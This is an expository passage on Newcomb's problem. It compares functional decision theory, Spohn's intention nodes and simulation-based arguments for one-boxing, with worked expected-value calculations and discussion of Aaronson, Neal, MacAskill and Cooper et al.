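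In MacAskill's case *Bomb*, you must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left costs nothing, but you can see a bomb in it that will certainly burn you to death. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take Right. FDT recommends taking Left. As a rule, taking Left saves $100 and carries a risk of death of only 1 in 10²⁴, which is worth it unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. But you already know that you are in the rare case where following the rule will kill you.

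A theory that used logical nodes and updated on the bomb's presence would recommend Right, so the case counts against updatelessness, not logical nodes. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate over such recommendations as an impasse and notes that many people think FDT's supporters and academic decision theorists are trying to do different things. The supporters ask which rule it would be best to have, while the academics ask what to do when faced with the bomb.

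### Is the act still what the agent evaluates?

Yudkowsky and Soares give a general formula for expected utility that covers EDT, CDT and FDT, and say that the theories differ only in how the agent works out what would happen under each option. They call FDT "a cousin of CDT". Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that if this were the only difference, FDT would be a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper understood it, one that takes an unusual view of counterfactuals.

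He thinks it can't be, because of cases like blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay, and rarely threatens anyone who won't. FDT recommends refusing, because if your function returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably have left you alone. But in the situations that make refusing look attractive, nobody has threatened you, so you have nothing to refuse, and these situations can't be what would result from your refusal. FDT evaluates the output of a function, and in these situations that output doesn't lead to an act of refusing.

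### If a function had returned something else

If an agent's decision function returns "one box" for a given problem, that is a mathematical fact, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is. To evaluate two-boxing, she has to suppose that the function returned "both boxes", which is impossible. This is the problem of *logical counterfactuals*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of them.

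Schwarz gives three reasons to doubt that such an account is available. First, supposing that the function returned a different output contradicts mathematics, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the function had returned something else, the opaque box would have been empty and would also have held a million dollars. Second, the agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic while making the supposition. Since arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, her probabilities are no longer consistent. Third, a function has outputs for many problems, and it is unclear whether changing one output should change others. If it does, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. MacAskill adds that a world with different arithmetic would presumably have different laws of physics, and perhaps no atoms, in which case there would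 be no boxes of money.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The comparison helps while the agent is unsure what her function will return, but less once she has worked out that she will take one box. To consider taking both, she must then suppose something she knows is false, and mathematicians who do that are usually trying to derive a contradiction.

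Their formal theory has a better answer to the worry that anything would follow. The agent receives a graph showing what depends on L, rather than deriving consequences from the false statement. The operation do(L = b) sets L to b and recalculates only the variables downstream of it, which leaves arithmetic and atoms unchanged. But someone has to supply the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares regard finding these dependencies as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Experimenters can randomly assign acts or even decision rules to people and record what happens, but no experiment can give a mathematical function a different output. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem".

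Schwarz wonders why the agent has to suppose anything impossible, when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is false but possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent imagines using some other decision function. They object that the being predicted the function she actually has, so she must also imagine that it made its prediction as if her function behaved like the substitute, which brings back the original difficulty. Schwarz's suggestion may still be adequate for Newcomb's problem. If the agent had been of a different kind before the prediction, an observant being would have noticed, as it would in Sjölander's model. The suggestion doesn't cover the twins, since changing one would not causally change the other.

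### When two processes compute the same function

FDT also needs facts about which physical processes compute which functions, and MacAskill doubts that there are any. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means "negative" there, the foreign calculator computes a different function from ours. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it computes the same function. The physical process is the same on both readings. MacAskill concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

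This example threatens the advice less than he suggests. On either reading, anyone who knows how the two calculators work can infer one display from the other. The agent needs a systematic connection between her function's output and the being's prediction, and relabelling the output does not break that connection.

MacAskill has a stronger version of the objection. On most accounts of computation, a physical process carries out very many algorithms at once, because its states can be matched with the steps of a computation in many ways. Part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes with her choice. Defenders of FDT agree that a good account must exclude such matches. One of them replied that anyone who thinks consciousness depends on computation needs such an account too, which may be true but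 doesn't supply one. Levinstein and Soares also say that a full version of FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms, since no human predictor computes exactly the same function as the person she predicts.

MacAskill argues that this makes FDT's advice change abruptly. Suppose a brain state both disposes people to take one box and mechanically causes the million to be in the box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. If we gradually replace the mechanism with someone who examines the brain state and works out what the person will do, at some point a tiny physical change switches FDT's advice to taking one box.

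A defender of FDT pointed out that every theory that compares expected values has points at which a tiny change alters its advice. The agent can also be unsure whether the being computes her function. If she otherwise accepts the standard graph and thinks that a being that computes her function is right 99% of the time, the threshold is the same as for backward causation, so she should take one box if her credence that the being computes her function is above 1/980. The change in advice is then less arbitrary, because it depends on her uncertainty. But she needs some idea of what she is uncertain about, and without an account of shared computation it is hard to say what would make her credence too high or too low.

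### Logical nodes and intention nodes

Spohn's intention node and FDT's logical node play the same role in the graph. Either one supports one-boxing only if the agent evaluates that node instead of the act. Yudkowsky and Soares list Spohn's paper among earlier work that resembles FDT, and MacDermott and colleagues compare it to the version of FDT that uses observations.

Spohn's account requires the intention to exist before the prediction, so he must assume that people who first hear of the boxes after the prediction already had a hidden commitment. FDT requires only that the being can work out how these people will reason once they hear of the boxes. FDT is therefore a better fit for Neal's version of the problem, in which participants have plenty of time to reconsider.

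Spohn's node is easier to investigate, because his arrows represent ordinary causation. A scanner could detect an intention, and an experimenter could persuade people to form different intentions and see whether the being's predictions change. The experiment could show that the predictions change with people's reasoning, but not that a person at the boxes should treat the prediction as something her choice settles.

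The two nodes can also lead to different advice about smoking. In Spohn's story, the desire to smoke causes cancer, so he advises against having the desire, and therefore against smoking. FDT's advice depends on how the desire relates to the decision function. If the desire is an input to the function, changing the output changes neither the desire nor the risk of cancer, so someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. If the harmful state arises only once she decides to smoke, it is an effect of the output, and FDT agrees with Spohn.

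## When the chooser may be the predictor's simulation

An agent who follows FDT evaluates an output that determines both her act and the prediction. In another argument for one-boxing, she influences only one of the two but doesn't know which. Suppose the being makes its prediction by running a detailed computer simulation of the participant's deliberation, and the simulated participant has the same experiences as the real one, so neither can tell which she is.

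Let S be the simulated participant's choice. Leaving out the earlier state of the participant, which influences both choices, the graph is

S → P → M ← B

Every arrow runs forwards in time. If the person deliberating is real, she sets B, and taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, she sets S, and taking one box causes the being to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. Assume for now that she wants the real participant to have as much money as possible either way. If s is her credence that she is simulated, the expected advantage of one-boxing is

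1,000,000s − 1,000(1 − s) = 1,001,000s − 1,000

If the chooser is equally likely to be real or simulated, one-boxing gains her an expected $500,000 and loses her an expected $500, for a net gain of $499,500. CDT recommends one-boxing whenever s, her probability of being the simulation, is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The dominance argument for two-boxing fails because two-boxing is better only in the states where she is real.

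This approach keeps the usual decision rule and direction of causation. It adds a *self-locating* belief, a belief about who or where one is. The agent evaluates "my choice" without knowing whether that is S or B.

### Earlier versions of the argument

In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered this as a way to take one box without believing that the future affects the past. Neal gave the same argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He wrote there that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on the idea twenty years earlier, and he credited Aaronson and a blogger called "Count Iblis" with reaching it independently. Lewis suggested in 1979 that a being could predict someone's choice by watching a replica of him choose, but did not consider that the chooser might be the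 replica.

Neal also used the argument to answer the two-boxers' claim that a friend who can see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes. If the participant is simulated, the friend may not exist. A friend who is simulated too, and who understands the situation, will advise taking one box.

### A predictor who simulates only sometimes

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, extend the argument to less accurate predictors. Suppose the predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it simulates the participant and follows the result, and on heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, so it is right 75% of the time.

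The probability that the participant is simulated depends on whether finding herself facing the boxes tells her anything about the coin. She would face them at least once however it landed, so perhaps it tells her nothing. In that case, tails has probability 1/2, and she has a 1/2 chance of being the simulation if the coin landed tails, so the probability that she is simulated is 1/4. Alternatively, she might consider herself equally likely to be any of the three possible choosers, two under tails and one under heads. Only one of the three is simulated, so the probability is 1/3. The same disagreement arises in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake someone once or twice depending on a coin toss and she can't remember any earlier waking.

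One-boxing is better by $249,250 on the first answer and by about $332,667 on the second, so the dispute doesn't change what CDT recommends here. It matters only if the being rarely simulates anyone. For an agent who counts choosers, CDT recommends one-boxing if the being simulates more than 0.1% of the time, which makes its predictions right more than 50.05% of the time, exactly EDT's cutoff. On the other answer, the cutoff is about 50.1% accuracy.

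Cooper and colleagues prove a general version of this agreement. If the agent counts choosers in the right way, CDT always permits the policy that, by EDT's standard, she would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Their methods require the prediction to vary continuously with her probability of taking one box, so a predictor that fills the box only when that probability exceeds a sharp threshold doesn't qualify. They also show that in some discontinuous cases no reasonable self-locating beliefs would make CDT permit the best policy.

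### Prediction from statistics

A predictor that is right 75% of the time might not simulate anyone. In his 2026 paper, Neal describes a realistic predictor who sorts people into categories by factors such as education, height and brain volume, and knows how often people in each category take one box. The predictor could collect these figures by falsely persuading an earlier group that they were already facing an accurate predictor.

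In one of his examples, 80% of people are in a first category, where 5% take one box, and 20% are in a second, where 55% do. The predictor expects one-boxing from everyone in the second category and a random 13.9% of the first, so it correctly predicts 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. As with MacAskill's Scots, EDT disagrees with CDT only if the participant doesn't know her category or how the predictor treats it.

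Neal defends two-boxing here, and the average winnings in his example help to show why:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| First category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

Within each category, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers. One-boxers do better overall only because most of them are in the second category, and taking one box doesn't move anyone into it.

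Neal's own argument uses an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and nobody's otherwise. Suppose a participant knows only that either 80% or 20% of people would take one box, thinks the two equally likely and regards herself as typical. If she takes one box, she should be 80% confident that the majority would too. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet everyone finds the same amount in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, who therefore can't defend their choice by pointing out that they end up richer. Neal thinks the same causal reasoning applies to individual predictions, but is harder to follow there because many unknown influences connect people's choices with the predictor's data.

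Ahmed rejects a similar argument about a participant who could take a genetic test that would reveal the prediction. He holds that she faces different problems before and after the test, so different acts may be rational. Neal answers with a case in which a lesion causes cancer and also influences which decision rule people follow. EDT seems to recommend paying for a test for the lesion and then smoking whatever the result. Neal calls this clearly irrational, since the result would not change what the person does.

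### Whether accurate prediction requires simulation

Neal recommends two-boxing when the predictor uses statistics and one-boxing when it uses a simulation. He thinks only a simulation could be right 99.99% of the time, because someone's choice may depend on whether she recalls a particular memory or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Aaronson calls predicting the choice "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could predict everything else about you. In his example, a participant thinks of a summer camp, a counsellor and a candy bar, counts 27 letters in their names, and takes one box because 27 is odd.

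One of Aaronson's readers replied that the being might need to model only a small part of the brain, and later added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the being could check whether a person knew and accepted it. This is a good objection. The letter-counting example shows that a being must know a great deal to be right about *everyone*, but if few people decide in such ways, it could be right 99% of the time without simulating anyone. Letter-counters could then suspect that the being's record doesn't apply to them, and Neal would say they are not facing Newcomb's problem. But someone with firm, ordinary views would have no such reason to doubt that the record applies to them.

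A predictor can be moderately accurate without simulating the chooser. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson describes a simple program he wrote that predicted which of two keys people would press next, using only patterns in their earlier presses. It was right about 70% of the time. Neal discusses a 1992 experiment in which Shafir and Tversky told 40 people, falsely, that a program had predicted their choice in a small Newcomb problem. Of the 40, 65% took one box. A simple rule based on their earlier answers would have predicted about 70% of the choices, though that figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people.

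Nobody knows whether an accurate simulation of a person is possible in principle. Quantum mechanics rules out a perfect copy of a brain's state, but thought may depend only on coarser features that a being could measure. Neal suspects that a being could create a conscious simulation very like the participant, but that some people's simulations would often choose differently from them.

### Several simulations

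If single simulations are unreliable, the being might run several and follow the majority. Neal considers three, and supposes that the real participant and all three simulated ones choose at random, each taking one box with the same probability p. The probability that at least two of the simulated participants take one box is

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

The real participant's expected payoff is $1,000,000q + $1,000(1 − p). This is highest when p is about 0.99983, where it comes to $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than she would get by always taking one box. A small chance of taking both boxes adds about 17 cents to the expected payoff from the transparent box and subtracts only about eight cents from that of the opaque one, because a single deviating simulation doesn't change the majority.

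The same probability suits someone who doesn't know which participant she is. She is real with probability 1/4. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

This is zero at p ≈ 0.99983, so she has no reason to regret either result of her random choice. If the others were slightly more likely to take one box, she would prefer both boxes, and if they were slightly less likely, she would prefer one. Neal concludes that it is wrong to treat the real and simulated participants as a single person who must always make the same choice.

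However, the formula favors two-boxing if p is 0. The others then all take both boxes, and one dissenting simulation can't change the majority, so two-boxing is better by $250. If every participant expects the others to two-box and chooses accordingly, the real one leaves with $1,000. CDT therefore permits two stable policies, one worth about $1,000,000 and the other $1,000. In a different problem with several stable policies, Neal finds it reasonable to choose the one with the highest expected value. That principle would select one-boxing here, but it is an addition to CDT's usual rule, which takes the others' choices as given. With only one simulation, the principle is unnecessary, because one-boxing is better whatever the other participant does.

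### Consciousness and concern

The argument also requires the simulation to be conscious. Neal assumes *functionalism*, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. If a simulation had no experiences, a participant who was certain she had experiences would know she was real. Neal thinks she should then treat the being like one that predicts from statistics, and take both boxes.

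She doesn't have to be convinced of functionalism to favor one-boxing, though. Suppose she is only 1% confident that the being runs a conscious simulation, and that if it does, she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. If her own experience doesn't change that 1%, her probability s of being the simulation is 0.005, and one-boxing is better by about $4,000. To take both boxes, she would have to be about 99.8% sure that there is no conscious simulation, or 99.9% sure if she weights each possibility by the number of choosers in it.

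Cooper and colleagues suggest that a participant might identify with the prediction even if the predictor doesn't simulate her, because the prediction matches what she does. Aaronson goes further and defines "you" as anything sufficient to predict your future behaviour. This makes the argument much easier to apply but much less convincing, because a correct note reading "one box" also matches the participant's choice, and nobody wondering what to do could be the note.

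The argument also requires a simulated participant to care about money that she will never receive. The forum post *Simulation aware causal decision theory* concedes that the argument may fail here, though its author thinks a designer would want an agent to behave this way. Aaronson assumes that her goal is to maximise the real participant's earnings. Neal accepts that if she would not care about the real participant after learning that she was simulated, she should decide as if she were real, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes. But he finds such indifference bizarre. He argues that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about her exact present self would have no reason to care about her own future either.

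This last argument is weak, because the real participant is not the simulation's future self. The being will probably switch the simulation off soon after it chooses, and someone can care about what will happen to her without caring equally about a duplicate. But the case for one-boxing requires very little concern for the real participant. Suppose a participant is equally likely to be real or simulated and, if simulated, values each dollar the real one receives as much as k dollars of her own. One-boxing is then better whenever k is above 0.001. A participant who plans to give the money to charity needs no special concern for her counterpart.

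The same uncertainty wouldn't give two selfish twins in a prisoner's dilemma a reason to cooperate. Whichever twin the agent is, she gains $1,000 by defecting, and only the other twin loses.

### Whether it is still Newcomb's problem

In Nozick's story, the agent knows that the being has already filled the box or left it empty. A participant who may be simulated doesn't know this, because if she is, the being will fill the real box or leave it empty only after she chooses. Neal admits that this could count as breaking the rules of the problem. If it does, he says, then no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is possible. That leaves only problems with less accurate predictors, and in those he recommends two-boxing.

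A two-boxer can therefore accept the calculation without changing her view of the original problem, since she has always agreed that an agent should take only the opaque box if doing so might cause the being to fill it. If the participant knew she was real, s would be 0 and CDT would again recommend both boxes. But if the simulation also knew what it was, it would take one box for the real participant's sake, and the being's prediction would be wrong.
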